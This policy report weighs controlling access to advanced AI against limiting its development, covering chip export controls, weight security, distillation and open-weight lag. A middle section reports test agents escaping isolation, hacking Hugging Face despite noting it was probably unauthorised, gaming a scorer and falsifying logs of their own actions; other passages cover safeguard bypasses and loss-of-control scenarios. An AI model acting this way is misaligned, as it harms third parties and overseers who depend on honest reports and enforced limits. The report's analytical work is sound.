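# Controlling Access to Advanced AI or Limiting Its Development: Offence, Defence and Export Controls

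## Controlling who can use AI and limiting what is built

Companies and governments can try to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. They can control who uses the most capable systems and who gets the chips needed to build them. Or they can limit development itself, so that some systems are delayed or never built. Much of the argument over AI policy in 2026 is about how to choose between these strategies or combine them.

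Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, illustrates this choice. It is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and is unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model could also write exploits, code that uses a flaw to break into a system. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but the AI Security Institute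 (AISI), a British government body, ran its own tests and found the model a step up from earlier frontier models. When the testers gave it network access and told it to attack, it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks.

Anthropic gave access to the model only to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. In October it set up three tiers of access to its most capable models, which security professionals can apply for. In November OpenAI similarly released GPT-6 Cyber first to a small group of vetted customers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

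In August, by contrast, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, or Z.ai, openly released GLM-5.3, a model with comparable skills on some tests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that it produced 50 successful exploits in 410 attempts against a component of the Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent two weeks evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners before letting anyone download it.

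The extent of the harm from such a release is disputed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judge that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they grant that defenders also benefit. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier claim that the world would have coped if Mythos itself had leaked in April, but he admits to being nervous.

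Nobody tried the remaining option, which was never to train the model. Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skill to its general ability with code, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the weak points in it. On that account, a developer who wanted to avoid the hacking skill would have had to give up much of the programming skill that customers pay for. Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses are called "dual-use", and software flaws are an extreme case because attackers and defenders both have to start by finding the flaw.

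### Access control and development limits

From here on, access control means any measure that determines who may use an existing capability or have the inputs for building it. A development limit is any measure that stops or slows the creation of more capable models, regardless of who would use them. Anthropic's partner list is an example of access control. A law against training any model above a certain size would be a development limit, and it would apply equally to developers of medical software and developers of weapons.

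Keeping a finished model entirely inside the company that made it is a form of access control, although from the outside it may look like a decision not to build. The model still exists, so the company's staff can use it and a thief can copy it.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar division. It traces harm along a sequence: someone develops a capability, it becomes available to users, someone uses it harmfully, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. The paper separates "development interventions" from "diffusion interventions", which affect who gets a system and how much access they have. It calls any intervention later in the sequence adaptation. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make its staff's names and contact details harder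 to find, so that the emails are harder to write. It can also train staff to recognise the emails, restrict sensitive files to a few employees, or plant false documents on its servers so that what the criminal steals is worth less. None of these measures depends on which AI model the criminal used or how he got it.

Bernardi and colleagues count training a model to refuse harmful requests as a development intervention. This report counts it as access control, because the model still has the ability but does not provide it to the person asking. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology, however, nobody can use that knowledge, so this report counts the removal as a small development limit. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing it may hinder students and scientists who want to fight disease.

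### From chip to user

Training or running an AI model takes computing power, which the field calls "compute". Analysts measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, the first and largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

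An export control is a law that requires a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries, persons or uses. The case for starting with chips is that they are physical. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares them to enriched uranium because officials can count them, track them and inspect the buildings that house them, which they cannot do with an algorithm. The paper also cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. That correlation, taken across models of very different sizes, does not show how far a determined developer could get with fewer chips and better methods, and methods do improve. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in compute, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance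 for a tenth of the price.

The next step is the training run. Developers feed the model text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. A second round of training then adapts the model to particular work, such as programming. Limits on development apply most directly to this step. A government could cap the number of operations in a run or require a permit before one starts, and a company could decline to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage a rival's training run if they think it threatens them, and that mutual fear of this could delay the most dangerous systems without any treaty.

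Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion of them, which at one byte each would fill about 320 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so a developer that wants to control access has to guard them against hackers and its own employees. Meta shared the weights of its Llama model with researchers on request, and they leaked online within a week. A rival can also acquire part of a model's ability without its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI reports that groups are attempting this with its models.

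The developer then decides how to release the model. It can keep the weights on its own computers and serve the model through an application programming interface (API), through which customers send requests and receive answers, or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a fair account of the trade-offs. Users of an open-weight model can run it privately, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or retire it. Some safety research also needs the weights. But the developer permanently loses the power to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, because copies remain on machines that outsiders cannot see.

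When a developer serves a model itself, it can use safeguards such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring for suspicious use. Users still find phrasings that get past these safeguards, but the developer can then repair the filter or close the account. After an open release, only what the developer built into the weights remains, and AISI finds that people who hold the weights can often remove refusal training easily. In simulated tests of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

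At the end of the chain, a company can control access by checking users' identities, asking for a professional reason, and giving different people different versions. Governments can also intervene at this point, as the United States did in June 2026 with an export-control order against two Anthropic models. Beyond controls on users, society has broader defences, such as patched software, trained staff, and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

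### Who might do the harm

How well a control works depends on whom it has to stop. Individuals acting alone lack the money and staff to train a frontier model, so they depend on a service that someone else runs or on weights that someone else has published. User vetting and safeguards can therefore constrain them as long as the weights stay closed.

Criminal groups have more money to buy stolen accounts, rent chips and hire skilled people. But they want a profit, so a measure that makes an attack more expensive may be enough to send them elsewhere. Even so, Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it warns that the figure is hard to estimate.

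Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can deter a great power because it has a great deal to lose. Terrorist groups want the harm itself, so expense and the prospect of punishment deter them less reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend completely denying the capability to "rogue actors", their term for terrorist groups and small pariah states.

States differ greatly in AI capability. Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored cyberattacks, but only China among them has companies near the frontier of AI. A state that can train its own models has little need to pass an American company's identity check, but it needs chips and may try to steal model weights. The categories also overlap. In one scenario that Bernardi and colleagues describe, a criminal breaks into an arms manufacturer and sells what he finds to a government.

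| Tool | Where it acts | Whom it constrains | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Chips | Developers and data-centre operators in countries that cannot get a licence | Access control over an input, and a development limit on those countries |
| Limits on training | Training run | Every developer under the rule, and everyone who would have used the model | Development limit |
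| Security of weights | Weights | Thieves and leakers, including foreign states and the developer's own staff | Access control |
| Keeping weights closed | Release | Anyone outside the company who wants to run or alter the model independently | Access control |
| Safeguards | Served model | Users who ask for harmful help, and some with legitimate reasons | Access control |
| User vetting | User | Applicants whom the company or a government turns away | Access control |
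| Defences in society | After the model is in use | Attackers, whatever model they have | Neither |

### Where the strategies overlap

The entry for chips is hard to classify, which matters for nearly every policy that comes later. A chip export control is access control because it determines who may have an input. It is also a development limit for the country that cannot buy the chips, because its companies can train fewer or smaller models than they would like. Bengio and colleagues describe the first stage of training as particularly sensitive to policies on access to compute. But the same rule leaves developers in the exporting country free to build whatever they want, so it may hold back the world's second-best model without limiting the best.

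Describing a measure as controlling access or limiting development therefore requires saying for whom. A cap on training in a single country is also lopsided, but in the opposite direction, because it binds that country's developers and not foreign ones. Renting chips complicates things further, because a company can train a model on chips that it never owns and that sit in another country. A US rule of November 2026 addresses this practice.

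Some proposals try to give buyers access to AI while limiting what they can develop. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could carry software that lets them connect only to other chips on an approved list, or that blocks training unless someone authorises it. If this worked, an exporter could sell chips that a foreign hospital could use to run an existing model but a foreign laboratory could not use to train a new one.

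## Is misuse by malicious actors the main danger?

Most arguments for restricting access to AI start from misuse, meaning a person's use of an AI system to cause harm intentionally. If that is the main danger, governments and companies should concentrate on controlling who gets the most capable systems. But an AI system might do great harm without a malicious user, and the worst misuse might come from governments or companies that already have the most capable systems. Checking customers' identities would do little to prevent either kind of harm.

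The argument for putting misuse first goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI makes it cheaper to cause harm on a mass scale.
2. Some people and groups want to cause such harm.
3. Governments cannot deter all of them, or catch them all in time.
4. Therefore only a small number of people should have access to the most dangerous capabilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues use this reasoning to recommend keeping such capabilities from terrorists altogether. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner lays out almost the same steps, but she accepts only the premises and rejects the conclusion.

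### Testing the argument

The claim that AI makes mass harm easier is most plausible where a lack of expertise holds attackers back. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the group had limited expertise and fear that AI could give a similar group the knowledge to make a biological weapon. They report that some models without biological safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

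Neither finding shows a novice succeeding with AI's help. A virology test measures only knowledge, and a company's inability to rule out a danger doesn't show that the danger is real. Trials that compare novices working with and without AI are better evidence, and if they repeatedly showed little difference, this premise would be doubtful.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft that has not been peer reviewed, cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in which AI models tried to attack a simulated company network. A full attempt cost about £65. The best public models got more than halfway, but none finished. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. Cheap break-ins of this kind fall far short of the attacks that worry Hendrycks and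 colleagues most, such as wrecking power-grid transformers that take years to replace.

Aum Shinrikyo shows that some people want to cause mass harm, but it is much harder to say how many would try. A rough calculation shows why the number matters. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Suppose that one in ten million of them would attempt a mass-casualty attack in a given year, and that AI gave each attempt a 1% chance of success. There would be 70 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. If only 70,000 people had access, and they were just as likely to attempt an attack, the chance would fall to about one in 14,000.

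Every number in that calculation except the 700 million is invented, and changing the invented numbers can change the result greatly. If each of the 70 attempts had a one in 100,000 chance of success, the world could expect a successful attack about once in 1,400 years. The case for restriction therefore depends on how much AI improves the odds for people who would otherwise fail. The case would also be weaker if capable models were freely available for several years and hardly anyone attempted such an attack.

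One premise is that attackers will be hard to deter or to catch in time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which would encourage attackers who expect to escape blame. With a contagious pathogen, an arrest after the release comes too late. The NCSC, however, finds that attacks by current models are noisy and fairly easy for defenders to detect. Anthropic detected GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. But the attackers were using Anthropic's own service, and a few intrusions succeeded before the company stopped them. If they had used an open-weight model, no provider would have been watching. This premise would be weaker if investigators had a good record of stopping attacks early, including attacks that use open-weight models.

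Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if restrictions can last and no other defence would be enough.

Toner disputes the assumption that restrictions can last. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium to build. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective. She would rather use the time before a capability spreads to strengthen society's defences, and she supports limited restrictions that lengthen that time.

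Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that other defences would be enough. They argue that a cure takes far longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread, and that operators of power and water systems often leave software unpatched for years. If they are right, a short delay may not help much. Still, their argument supports keeping dangerous capabilities scarce for as long as feasible, but it is not evidence against Toner's claim that this may not be very long.

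The argument also does not establish whether misuse is the largest danger or only a serious one. Toner says her own case does not cover the risk of AI systems taking control from people. She suspects that many who argue for restriction because of misuse are at least as worried about that risk, but think it sounds more respectable to talk about hackers and terrorists.

### States that build their own models

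*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, divides the dangers into strategic competition between states, terrorism, and loss of control, meaning harm from an AI system acting in ways its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs, with no separate category for competition between states.

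The argument for worrying most about states is that they can do the most damage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect very advanced AI to speed up all military research, and suggest it might reveal the position of every nuclear submarine. A country that knew these positions might attack first without fearing retaliation. Its rivals would realise this, so the attempt to build such a system could itself start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon.

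These weapons are conjecture, and the paper does not estimate how likely they are. But a government might launch a preventive attack because it overestimates what its rival's AI can do, even if nobody ever builds such weapons.

Controls on chips and the protection of model weights could slow such a state down. User vetting would do less, but it would still help, since the group behind GTG-1002 used an American model even though China has AI companies near the frontier. A development limit would address the danger directly if it also bound the rival states. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would do so, because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid.

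### Harm without a malicious user

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways people could lose control of AI. Businesses and armies might hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer function without it. Someone might deliberately release an AI agent with instructions to survive and spread. (An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions on a computer, such as running code.) Or a developer might let AI systems do AI research with no people involved.

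To illustrate this last possibility, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if the copies only made overall progress ten times faster, they would fit a decade of development into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control highly likely if anyone does this at full speed with today's safeguards. They base this judgement on argument rather than experiment, and point out that nobody could safely rehearse the later stages.

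User vetting might stop someone who wants to release a dangerous agent, but it would not stop automated research, which would take place inside a company or government laboratory, among people authorised to use the system.

In July 2026 a developer's own tests provided some evidence of AI systems causing harm that nobody intended. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to measure how well they could break into software. It ran them as separate agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around these barriers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity.

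The research organisations METR and Redwood Research sent investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of activity. They relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the records, and they describe these tools as often unreliable.

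The agents did not appear to be trying to harm Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible as set, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. The attack was also pointless, because the agents already had a way to produce the right answers and the extra check they were trying to get past was not in OpenAI's version of the test.

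According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Both the isolation and the communication between OpenAI's staff failed. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of either, and the tests resumed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that the company did not know what its agents were doing to Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed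 the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

The news led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that this happened in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. In each case, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic blames misconfigured test environments run by a third party. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest case to April, about three months before Anthropic found it.

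These cases are weaker evidence of loss of control than OpenAI's, because the models were working from a false description of their situation. But they show that a developer's models can break into another organisation without the developer noticing for months. Meta has reported a similar case, according to Axios. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

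### Did the models fail, or the people?

Woodward and Rogoyski object to describing the OpenAI models as having "gone rogue", because people chose to disable the safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment. On this view, the models followed their instructions to find complex paths through computer systems, and nobody had reliably enforced any boundaries. The remedy would be better containment, which any organisation can practise on its own systems. This explanation fits Anthropic's three cases well.

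It fits the OpenAI case less well. Woodward and Rogoyski base their account of the incident on OpenAI's first disclosure and press coverage from July. The longer reports published on 26 August show that some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and then went ahead. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating. Wijk and colleagues found agents working out how to falsify the records of their own actions, and found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

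Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have removed these tendencies. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* therefore sets out planned changes to alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) as well as to containment, monitoring and incident response.

The damage was small compared with a pandemic or a war, so the incident is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But it shows that an AI system can attack someone without a malicious user. Excluding outside customers would not have prevented it, because OpenAI had never released the model responsible. Access control may matter more later, since OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and every additional organisation that runs such a model has to contain it properly.

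### Danger from those who keep their access

The misuse argument holds only if the people who keep access are less dangerous than those who lose it. Critics of restricted access reply that a small group with exclusive use of very capable AI is also a danger. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour restricting terrorists' access, describe how a state with a monopoly on such AI could use it for surveillance and make a totalitarian regime almost impossible to overthrow. A company with a similar lead could gain power over customers, competitors and perhaps governments.

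Power over AI is already highly concentrated. Woodward and Rogoyski say that the United States and China control about 90% of frontier computing power. They cite the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state at the hub of a global network can cut others off or monitor what passes through it. In June 2026, after the US order against two of Anthropic's models, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning, though they were not suspected terrorists. Some of them may have needed the models for defence, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries without comparable AI could fall behind their attackers.

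Enforcement can concentrate power too. If Toner is right about falling costs, a government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability from spreading would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, and the authority that did the monitoring would know a great deal about everyone.

One answer to this objection is that a company can restrict a model narrowly, for example by refusing to help with pathogens while hundreds of millions of people go on using the model for everything else. Narrow restrictions work less well when a dangerous skill is hard to separate from a useful one, as with hacking and programming, because the company may have to withhold the whole model. The objection therefore applies most strongly to restrictions on entire general-purpose models.

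Publishing the weights would not distribute power evenly either. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country's power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A government with a large data centre can run far more copies of an open-weight model than a citizen with a laptop. Open release would at least make it harder for the government to take away the citizen's copy.

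A limit on development could stop the leaders from pulling further ahead if it applied to them as well as to newcomers. But whoever enforced it would need the power to inspect and stop other people's work, so some power would still be concentrated in the enforcer's hands.

Nobody has a common measure for ranking terrorism, war, loss of control and the abuse of concentrated power. The case for access control is clearest against small groups that depend on other people's models, and it weakens as more of the danger comes from those who build the models themselves.

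| Source of danger | Access control | Development limits |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and other small groups using someone else's model | Reaches it while weights stay closed and vetting works | Reach it if they prevent the dangerous capability, but not for models already released |
| States that build their own models | Chip controls and secure weights can slow them; user vetting does little | Reach it only if they bind rival states too |
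| Someone deliberately releasing a dangerous agent | Reaches outsiders while weights stay closed; does little against insiders | Reach it if the agent needs a capability that nobody has built |
| Agents acting outside their instructions in a developer's own tests | Does little inside the company; limits how many other organisations must contain such models | Delay more capable agents; existing ones still need containment |
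| Automated AI research that escapes human control | Does little inside the laboratory; can keep weights and chips from other developers | Reach it directly if developers comply |
| Growing dependence on AI in business and government | Does little, because the users are legitimate | Slow it, but existing systems can still create dependence |
| Abuse of power by those who control AI | Can make it worse | Can restrain the leaders if they are bound too, but give power to the enforcer |

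## How capabilities spread beyond the leading developers

Access control works only while the people it excludes cannot get the same capability elsewhere. Someone outside a leading AI company can get it by training a similar model once that becomes affordable, by training one on the company's model outputs, by stealing the company's model weights, or by downloading a comparable model that another developer has published. These routes require very different amounts of money and skill, and a rule that blocks one may leave the others open.

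### Cheaper training

A developer that trains its own model needs chips, data and engineers who can keep a large training run going. It doesn't need a rival's cooperation, and no provider can cut it off from the result. The cost holds most people back, but it keeps falling.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two reasons why the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls. Newer chips deliver more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation. A developer that spends i dollars gets f_h(i) operations, which the algorithms of the day turn into a performance of f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, so a developer can train a better model for the same money or match an older one for less. For example, the cost of training a program to label photographs with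 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

The "access effect" is the fall in the price of a given level of performance, which lets more people reach it. The "performance effect" is the improvement a developer gets without spending more. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large AI company, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. A dangerous capability appears first in the large company's model. Later the mid-sized company can afford to train a model with it, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large company has a better model. In practice the leading companies have also increased their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million in 2023, more than twenty times the estimate for GPT-3 three years earlier.

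Staying ahead matters more against a commercial rival than against a terrorist because, as Toner points out, a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could use their better models to protect everyone else, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this would work in every field. Even a very good protein-prediction program might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one.

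A simple formula shows how quickly the access effect could work. Suppose that a capability costs C₀ to train today and that the cost falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the cost is:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If C₀ is $100 million, the cost reaches $1 million after about 4.2 years when g is 3 and about 2.6 years when g is 6. A capability that initially costs $1 billion would stay out of reach for only about 2.1 years longer when g is 3 and 1.3 years longer when g is 6.

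Researchers disagree about g. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year, and that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain a year. Multiplying the two gives a g of about 3.6. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Better algorithms alone could therefore give a g anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3. At 1.8, the fall from $100 million to $1 million would take almost eight years. The research group Epoch AI later compared models across many tests and estimated a somewhat faster rate.

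Small developers may also benefit less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain comes from methods that save the most compute in very large training runs. If this is right, a single value of g overstates how quickly an individual can catch up.

The formula also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, and leading developers publish less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4. A lower price also does not help a developer that export controls prevent from buying the chips. Small specialised models may avoid most of these difficulties. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help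 someone develop a biological weapon.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The developer can therefore skip some of the work of discovering how to make a model good at something. The most useful answers include a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its conclusion.

The imitator still needs a reasonably good model to start from, chips for further training, and enough accounts to ask millions of questions without attracting attention. The result is a partial copy of the stronger model. It may be much better than the starting model at the tasks the questions covered but very little better at others, and it also reproduces the stronger model's mistakes.

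US companies made serious accusations of distillation in 2026. In February Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says that in October Anthropic reported further distillation attempts on an industrial scale. Anthropic responded by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, because such edits had helped them extract reasoning traces, and by separating its models more strictly from one another.

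Senior US officials have repeated the accusations. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report of 18 November, reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China in April of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies found to have done so. The FBI has accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of copying Anthropic's technology. But by mid-November the government had not punished any Chinese AI company.

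Outsiders can do little to check these claims. The accusing companies hold the records, and they compete with the companies they accuse. Even complete records would show only who queried the models. To prove distillation, an investigator would also need to know what data the accused company used for training. Measuring how much that company gained would require comparing its model with a version trained without the disputed data. Large-scale copying has probably been attempted, but how much of the Chinese companies' progress it explains is unknown.

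Developers can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding reasoning traces, but they cannot prevent it entirely while they sell answers to the public. Users can also evade national restrictions. American AI companies officially bar users in China, but *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers commonly reach their models through intermediaries abroad. A model that only a few dozen vetted organisations can use, such as Claude Mythos Preview, is much better protected because a copier has fewer accounts to hide among.

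### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities the developer had not released. The thief still needs chips to run it, so a stolen model is most useful to a state or a large company.

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND set out five levels of security for model weights, based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
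|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND recommended keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored machines, letting fewer employees access them, and strengthening the software used for that access. It judged that companies could not reach the highest level of security without help from national security agencies and much more research.

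The public evidence of where laboratories stand now comes mostly from the laboratories themselves. When Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025, it said that the new measures should protect weights against most non-state attackers, but it did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated ones, such as well-resourced states. One of the measures limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. This works because weights are bulky. If a thief could send out only 10 megabytes a second, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters stored at one byte each would take him more than three days to copy, and the company might notice in time. (Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights.)

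OpenAI's incident in July 2026 is a reason to be cautious about such assurances. The weaknesses that let the company's own agents read its stored credentials might also have helped a skilled intruder, although the incident was not a theft of weights.

China also worries about theft. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that in meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, officials discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

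### Open release

Open release requires the least work from imitators, because another organisation has already paid for the training and shared the result. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Chinese companies have been willing to publish their weights because doing so has gained them trust, recognition and users around the world, at the cost of some revenue.

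A user needs only enough hardware to run the model, though that can be a lot for the largest models. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. But a user can rent such hardware or choose a smaller model. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and roughly $85 with the closed Anthropic models it used for comparison.

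V4-Pro's safeguards did little to slow AISI's testers. The model occasionally refused a task, mostly when asked to reverse-engineer software, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. Whether capabilities spread by this route therefore depends mainly on whether the developer publishes the model, and on any law governing that decision.

### How far open-weight models lag

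Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, AISI put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months. It had earlier found a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that need a security expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as February's leading closed models, and V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

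The lag was longer on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it tests models on fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stops because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

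AISI probably underestimates the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Its figures measure how long open models took to match the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026, which came before the large jump in hacking ability that AISI observed in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. Open models might take longer to match a jump of that size. However, GLM-5.3 reportedly came close to Mythos Preview on one set of browser exploits in August, four months after Anthropic announced that model. This suggests that open models may not take longer, although it is a single narrow test.

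More efficient training alone would not usually produce such short lags. A follower that uses the leader's methods with a fifth of the leader's compute will be about a year and a half behind if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and eleven months behind even if it improves 6-fold. A follower that trails by only four months must have more compute than that, better methods, or help from the leader's outputs, unless the tests make it look closer than it is.

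### The test of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. They found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, but well behind the best closed models (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

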